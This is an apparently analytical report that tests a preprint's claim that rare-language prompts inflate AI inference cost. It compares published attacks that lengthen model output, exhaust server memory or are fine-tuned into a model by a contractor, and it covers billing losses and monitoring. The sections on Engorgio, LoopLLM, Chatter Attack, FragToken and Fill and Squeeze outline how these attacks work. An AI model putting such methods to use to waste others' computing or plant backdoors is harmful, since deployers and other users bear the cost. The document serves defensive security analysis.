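Caria may already have the data to explain the delay in Grecanico. If he saved Ollama's complete responses, their separate timings and token counts would show whether the slow queries waited for the model to load or had unusually long prompts.

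In a new experiment, researchers should keep the model loaded throughout and discard the first few queries. Each measured prompt must be new to the server unless prefix caching is off. They should send one request at a time. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 128*, queueing alone made the time to first token 29.9 times as long on a single-GPU Ollama server that received two requests per second. The researchers should send the languages in random order, so that a warming GPU or a background program doesn't affect one language more than another.

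Translations of the same questions would measure the total effect of switching language, including the tokenization premium. Prompts with equal numbers of tokens would show whether unfamiliar text takes more resources to process even without that premium. The languages should also include different combinations of rarity and premium, such as Wolof, which is rare but has a low premium, and Amharic, which has a high one.

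Researchers need two tests to study the model's answers. In the first, the server should ignore stop tokens and generate the same number of tokens for every prompt, so that differences in total time and energy reflect the time and energy used per token. In the second, the model should be able to stop on its own, with a high output cap, so that researchers can count short refusals, switches to English and repetition loops. They should use a meter to record the whole machine's power in addition to the GPU's own reading, since some of the work may run on the CPU.

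Reducing the noise would help far more than adding queries. With the spread that Caria found in Grecanico, researchers would need about 3,300 queries per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in TTFT, or about 60 milliseconds. If TTFT for new prompts on a warm server varied by only 50 milliseconds, 11 queries per language would be enough. Before starting, the researchers should choose one main measure, such as energy per request, and correct for multiple tests on the others.

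They should then repeat the test on several models and machines. A difference is more likely to appear on servers that use speculative decoding, or that spread a mixture-of-experts model over many GPUs, than on a server running a dense model like Llama 3.

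## How does this compare with attacks that prolong the output?

Attacks designed to prolong answers have made them 10 to 30 times longer in the best cases, mostly on small open models whose weights the attacker could inspect. If the model replies in the rare language of the question, the answer is longer only by the tokenization premium, usually 1.3 to 3 times. Asking in a rare language doesn't require the attacker to search for a special prompt, but neither does asking for a detailed answer in plain English.

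The output cap limits every method that works by lengthening the answer:

largest increase in output = output cap ÷ length of an ordinary answer

If ordinary answers take 300 tokens and the cap is 4,096, no prompt can lengthen the output more than about 14 times. The highest published figures therefore depend partly on the cap the researchers chose and on how short the ordinary answers were.

### Sponge examples and the older tokenizers

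In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues crafted inputs to maximise a model's energy use and latency. The abstract reports a 10- to 200-fold rise in energy use across vision and language models. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on a different type of neural network, summarises the language results as roughly 30-fold increases in energy and latency on models whose internals the attackers could see. A single input also raised a commercial translation service's response time from about 1 millisecond to several seconds, although the attackers could only send it queries.

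Shumailov and colleagues' method for language models resembles the rare-language idea. According to *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, they packed more tokens into a sentence, which added work to cross-attention, the step in which a translation model uses the source text while generating its output. Most current chatbots have no cross-attention, but extra input tokens still add work during prefill. With a byte-level tokenizer, a prompt can contain at most about four times as many tokens as English text with the same number of bytes.

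Modern tokenizers weakened a later group of attacks more, those that made small spelling changes to a prompt. Older tokenizers replaced an unrecognised word with an "unknown" marker, so a typo could confuse the model. Modern ones split the misspelt word into familiar pieces, and the model usually still understands it.

In the Engorgio tests, sponge examples still raised the average output length from 179 to 834 tokens on Alpaca, an early chat model, but reduced it from 286 to 211 on another, Orca.

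### Suppressing the end of the answer

Engorgio keeps the model writing by making the end-of-sequence token less likely throughout the answer. The attacker runs a copy of the target model and uses its weights to search for a short prompt that has this effect, typically 32 tokens of incoherent text.

The researchers tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The largest increase was on Samantha, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, where the average output length rose 12.6-fold, from 314 to 3,952 tokens, under a cap of 4,096. On LLaMA-30B, it rose 3.2-fold, from 622 to 2,019 tokens, almost reaching the cap of 2,048.

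The effect weakens when a higher temperature setting makes the model's word choice more random. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, Samantha's average output fell from 944 tokens at a temperature of 0.1 to 406 at 0.7.

Other researchers have found Engorgio much less effective on chat models. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that it lengthened Vicuna's output from 233 to 285 tokens, compared with 313 to 789 in the original tests. They suspect that the fixed markers separating a user's message from the answer interfere with the attack. It worked better when they removed those markers and had the model continue a text.

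### Inducing repetition

LoopLLM exploits the repetition loops that sometimes occur by accident. Li and colleagues found that repeated text in a user's message has little effect on chat models, but a few repetitions in the model's own answer quickly make the next one almost certain. The attack therefore searches for text that gets the model to copy a repeated pattern into its answer, and the loop then usually continues to the output cap.

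With access to the weights, the stronger version of LoopLLM made answers 3 to 25 times as long on 12 open models. The largest increase was on Llama 2 13B, from 298 to 7,439 tokens under a cap of 8,192. The six models whose answers grew less than fivefold all had a cap of 1,024.

An attacker without access to the target's weights can develop the prompt on similar open models and hope that it transfers. Prompts that Li and colleagues developed on two Llama 3 models lengthened the average answer from 341 to 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 (2.7 times as long) and from 437 to 894 on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.0 times as long). They also report success rates of 43% and 37%, but they counted an attack as successful if more than two of 16 attempts reached the cap, so the average lengths are a better measure of the extra work.

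### Prolonging the reasoning

Reasoning models often reconsider their work before answering, and *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) exploits this to waste computation. Its prompts begin with about 20 tokens of meaningless text that lead the model to open its reasoning with a short expression of doubt. The search for this text favours candidates that keep the model's attention on that opening and keep it uncertain about what to write next. The model then works through the problem repeatedly in different words.

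These are the increases in output length on three sets of maths questions when the attacker has the model's weights:

| Model | School problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH-500) | Multiple choice (MathQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.5× | 7.5× | 18.1× |
| QwQ-32B | 3.3× | 1.8× | 1.7× |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.8× | 4.9× | 8.1× |

The 31.5-fold increase, from 424 to 13,346 tokens, was measured on one small model with one set of easy questions. Running time rose 22-fold, from 4.7 to 105.4 seconds. Accuracy fell from 99% to 70%, mainly because many answers reached the cap of 16,384 tokens before giving a result.

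A second version of the attack searches for prompts by repeatedly querying the target model instead of using its weights. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, it lengthened GSM8K answers from 240 to 2,860 tokens, or 11.9 times as long, and made answers on three harder benchmarks 2.6 to 3.2 times as long. The search scores each prompt it tries using the probabilities the model gives to particular tokens, which not every commercial service reveals. Prompts developed on other models had less effect, making answers 1.2 to 1.4 times as long on DeepSeek-R1 and 1.9 to 2.7 times as long on OpenAI's o3.

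Miao and colleagues also retested three earlier attacks on reasoning. OverThink and CatAttack add distracting material, such as an unrelated hard problem, which the model reasons about along with the question. The Excessive Reasoning Attack (ERA) uses the model's weights to search for text that prolongs the reasoning. They compared these with a plain instruction to reason exhaustively, on the same three models and question sets:

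| Method | Output length relative to normal |
|---|---|
| OverThink (four variants) | 0.5 to 7.0× |
| CatAttack | 0.9 to 2.3× |
| ERA | 0.9 to 2.9× |
| Plain instruction | 0.9 to 5.2× |

Researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to tune older ones carefully, so the first three rows may understate how well those methods can work. Still, the plain instruction required no search and no access to the model, and it often worked as well as the specialised attacks.

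### Writing the same text in more tokens

FragToken, the attack most similar to the language effect, makes a model write ordinary text in smaller tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but decoding just joins tokens together, so the word "court" can come from the single token "court", from "cou" and "rt", or from five separate letters. A model normally generates the standard split because its training data contained almost nothing else.

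Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, trained models to prefer smaller tokens. In one example, the modified model used 19 tokens for a sentence that normally takes eight, and a user would have seen nothing unusual. Their attacker is a contractor who fine-tunes a model before another organisation puts it into service. After delivery, the attacker doesn't need to send any requests, because the model uses extra tokens for every user.

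Splitting text as finely as possible would have multiplied the tokens in the 10,000 training answers by 4.55 on average, close to the fourfold limit that one token per byte sets for English. Training Llama 3.1 8B to write this way multiplied its output tokens by 4.11 but cut its accuracy on school maths from 84% to 58%. The final method splits text less finely. With it, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters used 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens for the same text, averaged over three benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, though maths accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points. On requests from the same collection as its training prompts, the modified Llama model used 4.01 times as many tokens.

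They then compared several methods on the same 50 requests, with a cap of 2,048 tokens:

| Method | Output tokens | Generation time |
|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | 0.81× | 0.71× |
| Plain request for a detailed answer | 2.73× | 1.69× |
| LoopLLM | 2.84× | 2.18× |
| FragToken | 2.56× | 2.44× |
| Model trained to repeat when it sees a trigger | 6.29× | 9.51× |

The last method reached the maximum possible increase, a factor of 6.29, since ordinary answers averaged 325.5 tokens and the limit was 2,048. FragToken's answers were 10% shorter in characters than the originals, so the extra tokens didn't come from longer text.

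This comes closest to directly testing how long a model takes to answer in a language with a premium of about 2.5. It suggests that generation time rises almost as much as the token count. But the timings may be unreliable, because another modified model in the test took 3.04 times as long while generating only 2% more tokens.

For comparison, the median premium for the African languages that Somide measured on the GPT-5 tokenizer is 1.88. Most tokenizers already split N'Ko into single bytes, the extreme splitting that damaged Llama's accuracy in the FragToken tests. FragToken lengthens every answer but not the prompt, while a rare language lengthens the prompt and only sometimes the answer.

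The attacks also differ in whose requests they affect. When LoopLLM prompts made up 10% of the traffic, total generation time rose by 12%. At the same share, FragToken prompts multiplied it by 2.56 because they also slowed the harmless requests. Someone who writes in a rare language can raise the cost only of their own requests. If a tenth of the users received answers with twice as many tokens, total output would rise by about 10%.

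### Making other users wait

Long answers do not necessarily delay other users. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on vLLM with LoopLLM attacks making up half to three quarters of the requests. Time to first token (TTFT) for ordinary users rose by only 3 to 5.7%. With continuous batching, an attacker's long request occupies one slot without blocking the others.

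This protection fails when the server runs out of spare memory, and long answers can then delay other users. In the main experiments, LoopLLM raised average TTFT on the same model from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds, and the server repeatedly interrupted active requests to free memory. In the Engorgio tests, long queues also formed on a small cloud service when only one user in ten was an attacker.

Wang, Fan and colleagues designed Fill and Squeeze, an attack that deliberately causes this memory shortage. Requests with long answers first fill the memory that all users' KV caches share, so new requests have to wait. Smaller requests then keep the server at its limit, so it repeatedly removes active requests from memory and later restores or recomputes their caches. The attacker estimates how full the memory is from the delay between tokens in their own answers.

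With prompts in plain text, ordinary users' average time to first token (TTFT) rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds on Qwen3-8B, about 75-fold, and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds on Gemma3-12B, or 742-fold. Once answers had started, the time per output token rose 5.6-fold on Qwen3-8B and 3.6-fold on Gemma3-12B. Most of the increase in TTFT is time spent waiting, and the experiments didn't measure energy, so the 742-fold delay doesn't indicate how much extra electricity the server used.

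The attacker needs only ordinary accounts, but has to calibrate the memory estimate on a similar server. The tests used vLLM's default rules, under which one large request at the front of the queue can delay smaller ones behind it. Spreading the model over eight GPUs provided enough memory to make the attack ineffective.

Extra tokens in a question contribute little to a memory shortage like this. At 131 kilobytes per token on Llama 3 8B, lengthening a question from 100 to 300 tokens takes another 26 megabytes, while an answer of 4,096 tokens takes about 537 megabytes. RepetitionCurse also targets the server, by sending too many tokens to the same experts, but no one has shown that ordinary text in a rare language does this.

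### What a rare language offers instead

The increases in this table measure different things, so a larger number does not always mean a more costly attack:

| Method | Largest reported increase | What the attacker needs | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge examples | Up to 200× energy; response time from about 1 ms to several seconds on a translation service | Model weights, or only queries for the translation service | Text that splits into many tokens |
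| Engorgio | 12.6× output length | Model weights | Incoherent prompt, very long answer |
| LoopLLM | 25× output length; 2.7× on a commercial model | Weights of the target or a similar model | Repeated symbols in the prompt and answer |
| Chatter Attack | 31.5× output length; 11.9× without weights | Weights or repeated queries | Meaningless opening, long and varied reasoning |
| OverThink | 7.0× output length | Ability to add text to the prompt | Unrelated problem beside the question |
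| FragToken | 4.01× output tokens for the same text | Chance to fine-tune the model | Nothing unusual |
| Fill and Squeeze | 742× TTFT for other users | Ordinary accounts and a similar server | Many readable requests, often with long answers |
| Plain request for detail | 5.2× output length | Nothing special | Ordinary request, long answer |
| Question in a rare language | Usually 1.3 to 3×, at most about 9×, output tokens for the same content | Nothing special | Ordinary question in an unexpected language |

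The last row is an estimate based on tokenization premiums and assumes that the model answers in the same language at the same length. The other rows are experimental results, mostly from conditions that favour the attacker.

Unlike most of these attacks, a question in a rare language doesn't require the attacker to search for a prompt that works on a particular model, and it looks like something a real user might ask. The same is true of a plain request for detail, which produced 2.73 times as many tokens in the 50-request comparison, a larger increase than most languages in Latin script would cause.

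The energy measurements that Wang, Xiao and colleagues made on an A100 allow a rough comparison on a single scale:

| Request | Output tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question and answer in English | 300 | 510 J |
| Question with three times as many tokens, answered in English | 300 | At most about 520 J |
| Same answer in a language with a premium of two | 600 | 1,025 J |
| Detailed answer in English | 819 | 1,402 J |
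| Answer that runs to a cap of 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | At least 7,000 J |

An attacker could also ask for a long answer in a rare language, and the two increases would multiply until the answer reached the output cap. Because providers set this cap in tokens, changing the language doesn't raise the maximum output of a single request. An answer in Farsi would reach the cap after less text than one in English.

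## Who pays for the extra computation, and how much?

An attacker whose account is billed by the token pays for the extra tokens. Someone else pays when the attacker uses a free chatbot, a flat-rate subscription, an exposed server or a stolen key. For a public chatbot at November 2026 prices, a language that triples the tokens in a question adds about 0.04 cents to a request, and one that also triples the tokens in the answer adds about 0.64 cents. The large losses reported so far came from stolen or badly configured keys and did not depend on language.

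### An attack on the bill

Economic denial of sustainability (EDoS), sometimes called denial of wallet, means making a service too expensive to keep running instead of knocking it offline. Cohen (2009), in *Cloud Attack*, credits the term to Christofer Hoff, then chief security architect at the IT company Unisys. Cloud companies charge customers for the computing they use, and many add machines automatically when traffic rises. Tripwire's *What is EDoS?* describes how fake requests exploit this by causing the cloud service to start more machines and charge the customer for them.

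Hoff compared EDoS with click fraud, in which someone clicks on a rival's advertisements to use up the rival's budget. He called ordinary flooding attacks "blunt force trauma" (quoted by Fortaine, 2010, in *OBESEUS*). He described EDoS as "death by a thousand cuts" because legitimate requests at apparently normal volumes drive up the bill (quoted by Ramasubramanian, 2010, in *OBESEUS*). Caria makes much the same claim about prompts in rare languages.

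People objected to the term from the start. *Pros and Cons of Cloud Computing in dealing with DDoS* (Donelan, 2009) quotes Roland Dobbins, who argued that every denial-of-service attack is about money and that this one needs no separate name. Someone replying to Cohen recalled an older version, in which hackers advertised a company's toll-free sales number as a free sex line and the calls blocked its phones. Hoff agreed that the problem wasn't new, but answered that most businesses lack the resources of Yahoo or Amazon to detect such abuse and expect their provider to deal with it.

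Another participant in the discussion pointed out a difference that matters more for AI services. Advertising companies accept responsibility for click fraud and treat it as a cost of doing business, whereas Amazon left its cloud customers to protect themselves. The contract therefore determines whether the provider or the customer pays for fake traffic.

### Where language gives an attacker leverage

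The victim's loss follows from a simple formula:

loss = requests × extra tokens × cost per token

Input and output tokens have different prices, so the extra cost of one request is:

extra cost = extra input tokens × input price + extra output tokens × output price

How much computation counts as extra depends on the baseline. If a real user asks a question in Farsi instead of English, only the additional tokens are extra. All the computation spent on an attacker's request is wasted, because nobody needed the answer, and the choice of language only changes how much is wasted.

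The amplification factor, here in dollars lost per dollar the attacker spends, depends mainly on how the service charges:

| Arrangement | What the attacker pays | Who bears the cost | What a rare language changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account, charged per token | The price of every token | The attacker | Raises the attacker's own bill |
| Free or flat-rate chat service | Nothing, or a fixed fee | The provider | Makes each message cost more |
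| Public chatbot whose deployer pays per token | Nothing | The deployer | Raises the bill for each question |
| Public chatbot on the organisation's own GPUs | Nothing | The organisation | Uses more electricity and capacity |
| Exposed server or stolen key | Nothing, or the price of the key | The owner | Very little |

On a paid account, the provider normally profits from extra tokens. If the price is twice the cost of the computation, an attacker spends two dollars to use one dollar of computing, and the provider keeps the other dollar. A tokenization premium raises the attacker's bill and the provider's computing cost together.

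Speculative decoding could be an exception, because a per-token price doesn't rise when tokens take longer to generate. In the earlier example, each token took 2.36 times as long when the acceptance rate fell from 0.8 to 0.3. If the provider's cost rose by the same factor, each dollar the attacker spent would buy $1.18 of computing instead of 50 cents' worth. The attacker would still be spending a dollar to cause the provider an 18-cent loss.

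An attacker with a paid account can also cost the provider more than they spend if they never pay the bill. Cohen noted in 2009 that fake credit card numbers had become easy to get, and some AI services still charge after use. But an attacker who doesn't intend to pay can run up the same debt with English prompts.

Most of those who pay the premium on paid accounts are therefore genuine users and the organisations that serve them. Somide models the costs of a bank's customer assistant, a medical triage line and a text-message service for farmers. Providers set their prices in dollars, so a fall in the local currency raises these bills further.

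With a flat-rate subscription, who pays for the extra tokens depends on whether the usage limit counts messages or tokens. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription allows 100 messages a day, and a user sends all of them. At 300 tokens per answer and a list price of $10 per million output tokens, the month's 3,000 answers would cost $9. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, they would cost $27, more than the subscription. Asking for detailed answers in English, which produced 2.73 times as many tokens in the FragToken comparison, would bring the figure to about $25. The provider's real cost is probably lower than the list price. If the limit counts tokens, a rare language only makes the attacker reach it sooner.

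### A public chatbot at current prices

The deployer of a public chatbot has the least protection from its contract, because visitors pay nothing and the provider charges for every token. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose the court's chatbot uses this model with 5,000 tokens of standing instructions and an output cap of 4,096 tokens. An ordinary English question takes 100 tokens and the answer takes 300.

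Prompt caching, Anthropic's version of prefix caching, lowers the price of the repeated instructions from $2 to $0.10 per million tokens. These are the costs per request:

| Request | Question tokens | Answer tokens | Without caching | With caching | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question in English | 100 | 300 | 1.32¢ | 0.37¢ | none |
| Premium of three on the question only | 300 | 300 | 1.36¢ | 0.41¢ | 0.04¢ |
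| Premium of three on question and answer | 300 | 900 | 1.96¢ | 1.01¢ | 0.64¢ |
| Answer that runs to the cap | 100 | 4,096 | 5.12¢ | 4.17¢ | 3.80¢ |

The figures with caching exclude the 1.25-cent charge for each time the service stores the instructions again, which it may need to do after five minutes.

Caching doesn't change the added cost, but it makes the percentage increase larger. Tripling the question and answer raises the total cost by 48% without caching and by 173% with it. Somide's highest multiplier, 8.9 times the English cost for N'Ko, assumes that all the text is in N'Ko. This chatbot's instructions stay the same, so a ninefold increase in the question and answer would multiply the total cost by 2.9 without caching and 7.9 with it.

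A fixed budget shows what this means for an attacker. Suppose the court allows $1,000 a month and real visitors send 100,000 ordinary requests, which cost $370 with caching. To use up the remaining $630, an attacker would need about:

- 170,000 ordinary questions in English
- 154,000 questions in a language with a premium of three, answered in English
- 71,000 requests for detailed answers in English, at 819 tokens each
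- 62,000 questions in the same rare language, answered in that language
- 15,000 requests whose answers run to the cap

Writing in a rare language helps an attacker who can send only a limited number of questions, provided the chatbot answers in that language. Even then, asking for more detail in English works almost as well.

The deployer's choice of model has a much larger effect. Anthropic charged one twentieth of the Sonnet 5.5 price for Haiku 5.5, its model for large volumes of simple tasks, and four times the Sonnet 5.5 price for Fable 5.2. A token from Fable 5.2 therefore cost 80 times as much as one from Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna matched those for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 respectively.

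The output cap matters just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and a price of $50 per million output tokens, so one answer of that length would cost $6.40. In the example, a premium of three on both question and answer would add the same amount to the cost of 1,000 requests.

Current price lists can make a language more expensive than its token premium suggests, partly because long prompts can cost more per token. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. A document of 40,000 tokens in English would cost 0.4 cents to process. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, the same document would take 120,000 tokens and cost 6 cents, or 15 times as much. A chatbot that accepts only short questions would never reach the threshold.

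Paid tools can also add to the cost. Both companies charge one cent per web search, the same as the price of 1,000 output tokens on Sonnet 5.5. In the shopping tasks that Kuang and colleagues tested, agents made up to 1.8 times as many tool calls in low-resource languages as in English. Those calls searched a product catalogue, but if each had been a paid web search, a task that took five searches in English would have taken up to nine in a low-resource language, adding up to 4 cents.

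### Electricity and lost capacity

Electricity makes up a very small part of these prices. Assume that it costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The A100 measurements by Wang, Xiao and colleagues allow a comparison with the price of output tokens on Sonnet 5.5:

| Output tokens | Price of the tokens | Energy on one A100 | Cost of the electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.30¢ | 510 J | 0.003¢ |
| 900 | 0.90¢ | 1,542 J | 0.009¢ |
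| 4,096 | 4.10¢ | At least 7,000 J | At least 0.04¢ |

The electricity costs about 1% as much as the tokens. The comparison is rough because the A100 was running a small model and Anthropic doesn't publish Sonnet's size. Krupp and colleagues' measurements on a model with 119 billion parameters give a similar result, about 11 cents of electricity per million output tokens. The rest of the machine and the cooling also need power, but even three times that amount is far below the $10 a deployer pays for those tokens. Busy servers use less energy per token.

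The electricity in Caria's experiment cost equally little. At the assumed 150 watts, an average answer in the familiar languages used about 1.7 watt-hours, which cost 0.034 cents, while an average answer in the unusual languages cost about 0.032 cents. Even at the preprint's highest amplification factor, 17.56 watt-hours per kilobyte, the electricity costs only a third of a cent per kilobyte sent.

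The preprint also presents an inflated invoice of €6,900. *A Referee Report on AI_Bleeding* says that this figure, too, rests on the assumed 150 watts. At €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a 150-watt GPU would have to run for 26 years to use €6,900 of electricity. A deployer paying per token could reach that bill much sooner, after several hundred thousand requests with questions and answers tripled in length.

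For an organisation that owns its GPUs, lost capacity usually matters more than power. Suppose one GPU generates 1,000 tokens per second across many simultaneous requests and draws 300 watts. Buying, housing and maintaining it costs $2 per hour over its lifetime. An attacker sends 100,000 questions in a language that triples the length of each answer from 300 to 900 tokens, which adds 60 million output tokens:

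| Cost of the extra 60 million tokens | Amount |
|---|---|
| GPU time | 17 hours |
| Electricity for those hours | $1 |
| Share of the hardware and upkeep | $33 |
| The same number of tokens at Sonnet 5.5 prices | $600 |

The last row is for comparison only, since the organisation would probably run a smaller model than Sonnet, and it wouldn't be billed the $33. If the requests arrived at night, when the GPU was otherwise idle, the organisation would lose at most the dollar of electricity. If they arrived at the busiest time of day, real users would have to wait, and the organisation might eventually need to buy another GPU. A server that normally runs at 40% of its capacity can absorb far more extra work than one at 95%.

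An organisation that rents GPUs and adds more automatically would pay for extra GPUs to replace the lost capacity. Hoff described this situation in 2009. Keeping the number of machines fixed prevents the extra expense but makes the service slower.

### Losses from stolen keys and open servers

Criminals have caused real losses far larger than those in these examples, but they did it by stealing access. They usually steal an API key, which works like a password and lets a program use a paid service. Security researchers call this theft LLMjacking. In *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024), Sysdig estimated that it could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day on the most expensive models of the time. Some of the thieves wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people whom AI companies had banned or who lived in countries under sanctions.

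Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, based on cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In some of these cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). The victims included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) puts losses at up to $1 million.

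A smaller bill can do more harm to a small company. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month with Google. In two days in February 2026, someone used their key to run up $82,314 in charges, mostly for images and text from Gemini 3 Pro. The developers would normally have spent that much in 38 years. The figures come from a Reddit post by one of the developers, who feared the bill would bankrupt the company. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* also reports this.

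An attacker would need to ask the court's chatbot about 8 million questions to run up the same bill, assuming a premium of three on both question and answer. The thief could choose the most expensive models and send requests without going through a chatbot.

Misconfiguration can have the same result. In June 2026, a relative of the owners of a Brazilian tyre shop posted on Google's developer forum about a $14,000 bill (*Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*). The family had created a key for Google Maps without restricting it to that service. According to the relative, the key later gained access to Gemini without warning, and strangers used it. The charges took ten hours to appear in the billing data.

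Attackers also look for AI servers that anyone on the internet can use without logging in. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security set up decoy servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The attackers searched for open servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Because the servers were decoys, the count measures how actively attackers search, but not how many real servers were open or what their owners lost.

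An open server running on the owner's own hardware limits the owner's losses, unlike a stolen key. A 300-watt GPU running nonstop for 30 days uses 216 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $43 at the assumed price. The owner also loses the use of the machine. If the open server instead passes requests on to a paid service, the bill can grow as quickly as with a stolen key.

Thieves have no reason to prefer a rare language. They want answers they can use or sell, and a language with a high token premium gives them fewer words per token. There appears to be no publicly known case of someone using rare-language prompts to run up costs.

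### The preprint's four scenarios

*AI_Bleeding* proposes four ways the effect could cause harm, but its abstract doesn't report any of them happening outside Caria's own tests. The first is economic denial of sustainability against an organisation that pays for a public AI service. The worked example uses this arrangement, where a high premium can add most to someone else's bill.

In the second scenario, code on a web page makes visitors' browsers send the requests. Spreading the requests over many visitors could get around a limit on requests per visitor. It doesn't change what each request costs the deployer, and the attacker would get the same benefit with requests in English.

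The third uses exposed Ollama servers, whose owners would pay in electricity and lost capacity, whatever the language of the requests.

In the last scenario, the services of leading AI companies pass the attack on to someone else without the companies' knowledge. The company, or the customer whose account is being used, would pay for the tokens needed to produce the requests, and the target would pay for answering them. An attacker using a paid per-token account would have to pay for producing the requests, which could cost more than the damage to the target.

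## Would ordinary monitoring notice such requests?

Most common controls would let through a single question in a rare language, because it is one small, harmless request. An attack large enough to cost real money would show up in request counts or spending. Software can easily detect that a question isn't in the expected language, but it can't determine from the text why someone sent it.

### What the common controls measure

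Operators of AI services usually have some of these controls in place:

| Control | What it measures | Does one rare-language question stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on requests per minute | Number of requests | No, it counts as one |
| Limit on tokens per minute | Input and output tokens | Yes, in proportion to the tokenization premium |
| Limit on payload size | Bytes in the message | Hardly, since a short question stays far below the usual limits |
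| Content classifier | Signs of a harmful request | No, if the question is harmless |
| Spending alert | Total cost over hours or days | No, only a large number of them would |

A request limit counts a ten-token reply and a 4,000-token reply the same, so it can be of little use against requests that produce long replies. In Miao and colleagues' simulated service, an attack that prolonged answers raised the number of requests running at once from 2.2 to 17.4, and a per-user rate limit only reduced it to 16.4.

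A token limit already counts the extra tokens that some languages need, so an attacker can't use more tokens by switching language. Suppose the court's chatbot allows 100,000 tokens per minute. If an English question and answer take 400 tokens, the limit allows 250 requests per minute, compared with 83 in a language that triples the token count. The gap is smaller if the service also counts the 5,000 tokens of standing instructions in each request. Switching language then raises the total per request from 5,400 to 6,200 tokens, or 15%, and the limit allows 16 requests per minute instead of 18.

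Token counts do not show when failed speculative decoding slows generation. Indusface, a web security company, recommends quotas based on cumulative tokens, inference time or overall resource use. A quota on inference time would account for the slowdown.

Content classifiers don't screen for inference cost. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on AI security, points out that a costly prompt can have ordinary wording. Checking answer quality doesn't help much either. Gu and colleagues note that a correct answer may hide an attack on cost unless the monitor also tracks signals such as timing, repetition or truncated output.

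Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, says a few requests with many tokens can run up a bill while the request dashboard shows no errors. Spending alerts measure cost, but often too late, because billing data lags by hours to days. Charges for Amazon's Bedrock AI service can take up to 24 hours to appear.

### Does the attack evade "all standard detection"?

According to the announcement, *New preprint*, Caria's method has "no volumetric signature" and "evades all standard detection". Volumetric detection means spotting abuse by the number or size of requests. The first claim is fair for a single request, but the second would need a test against detectors, and there is no sign of one. The abstract of *AI_Bleeding* reports timings and energy estimates but no detection rate, and the critics' review of its tables doesn't mention a detector.

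The recommendations in the preprint *The Threat Model Is Backwards* suggest that such requests are detectable. It proposes running fastText or langdetect, two programs that identify languages, on an ordinary processor before a request reaches the GPU, and monitoring the inference cost of each request. The announcement could still be right about "standard" monitoring if the term covers only request counts and content filters. The announcement also lists public-sector AI with "zero inference monitoring" as a target, but a service without monitoring would miss an expensive attack in English as well.

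The claim also fits badly with the main result. If unusual languages delayed the first token by 60%, an operator who records time to first token (TTFT) could see the delay by comparing languages.

In the court example, using up the monthly budget took about 62,000 questions in a language with a premium of three, with answers in the same language. That many would show up in both traffic and spending:

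| Traffic | Requests per minute | Spending per day |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors only | 2.3 | $12 |
| With the attack spread over 30 days | 3.7 | $33 |
| With the attack in one day | 45 | About $640 |

A slow attack nearly triples daily spending, which a daily alert would detect long before the end of the month. A fast attack could use up the budget before the billing data arrives, but it multiplies the request rate by 20. An operator who monitors both daily spending and request rate would notice either attack, but neither figure shows whether the language of the prompts was involved.

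### How many requests it takes to see a small effect

Averages over many requests can reveal an effect that is invisible in any one of them. To compare the average cost of two groups of equal size, such as questions in Italian and questions in Farsi, an operator needs about:

requests per group = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference in averages)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a test for an increase only, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. The standard deviation measures how much the cost varies between requests.

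Caria reports a 2.8% rise in time per output token. If the standard deviation is 10% of the average, the ratio in the last bracket is 10 ÷ 2.8, and the operator needs 158 requests per group. If it is 50%, they need about 3,900. The table compares this with the cost increases in the court example:

| Effect | Rise in average | Requests per group at 10% | Requests per group at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
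| Caria's time per output token | 2.8% | 158 | 3,900 |
| Premium of three on the question only | 11% | 11 | 265 |
| Premium of three on question and answer | 173% | A few | A few |

Caria found the 2.8% rise with only 30 requests per group. With an ordinary t-test, his p-value of 0.006 implies a standard deviation of about 4%. That is plausible when one machine generates answers of nearly equal length, but real traffic varies much more because some questions need far longer answers than others.

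The calculation also assumes that the operator has already sorted the requests by language. If the operator only compares this month's overall average with last month's, and one request in ten is affected, a 2.8% effect raises the average by 0.28%. Detecting that takes 100 times as many requests, or about 390,000 in each month at a standard deviation of 50%, which is more than the court's chatbot would ever receive.

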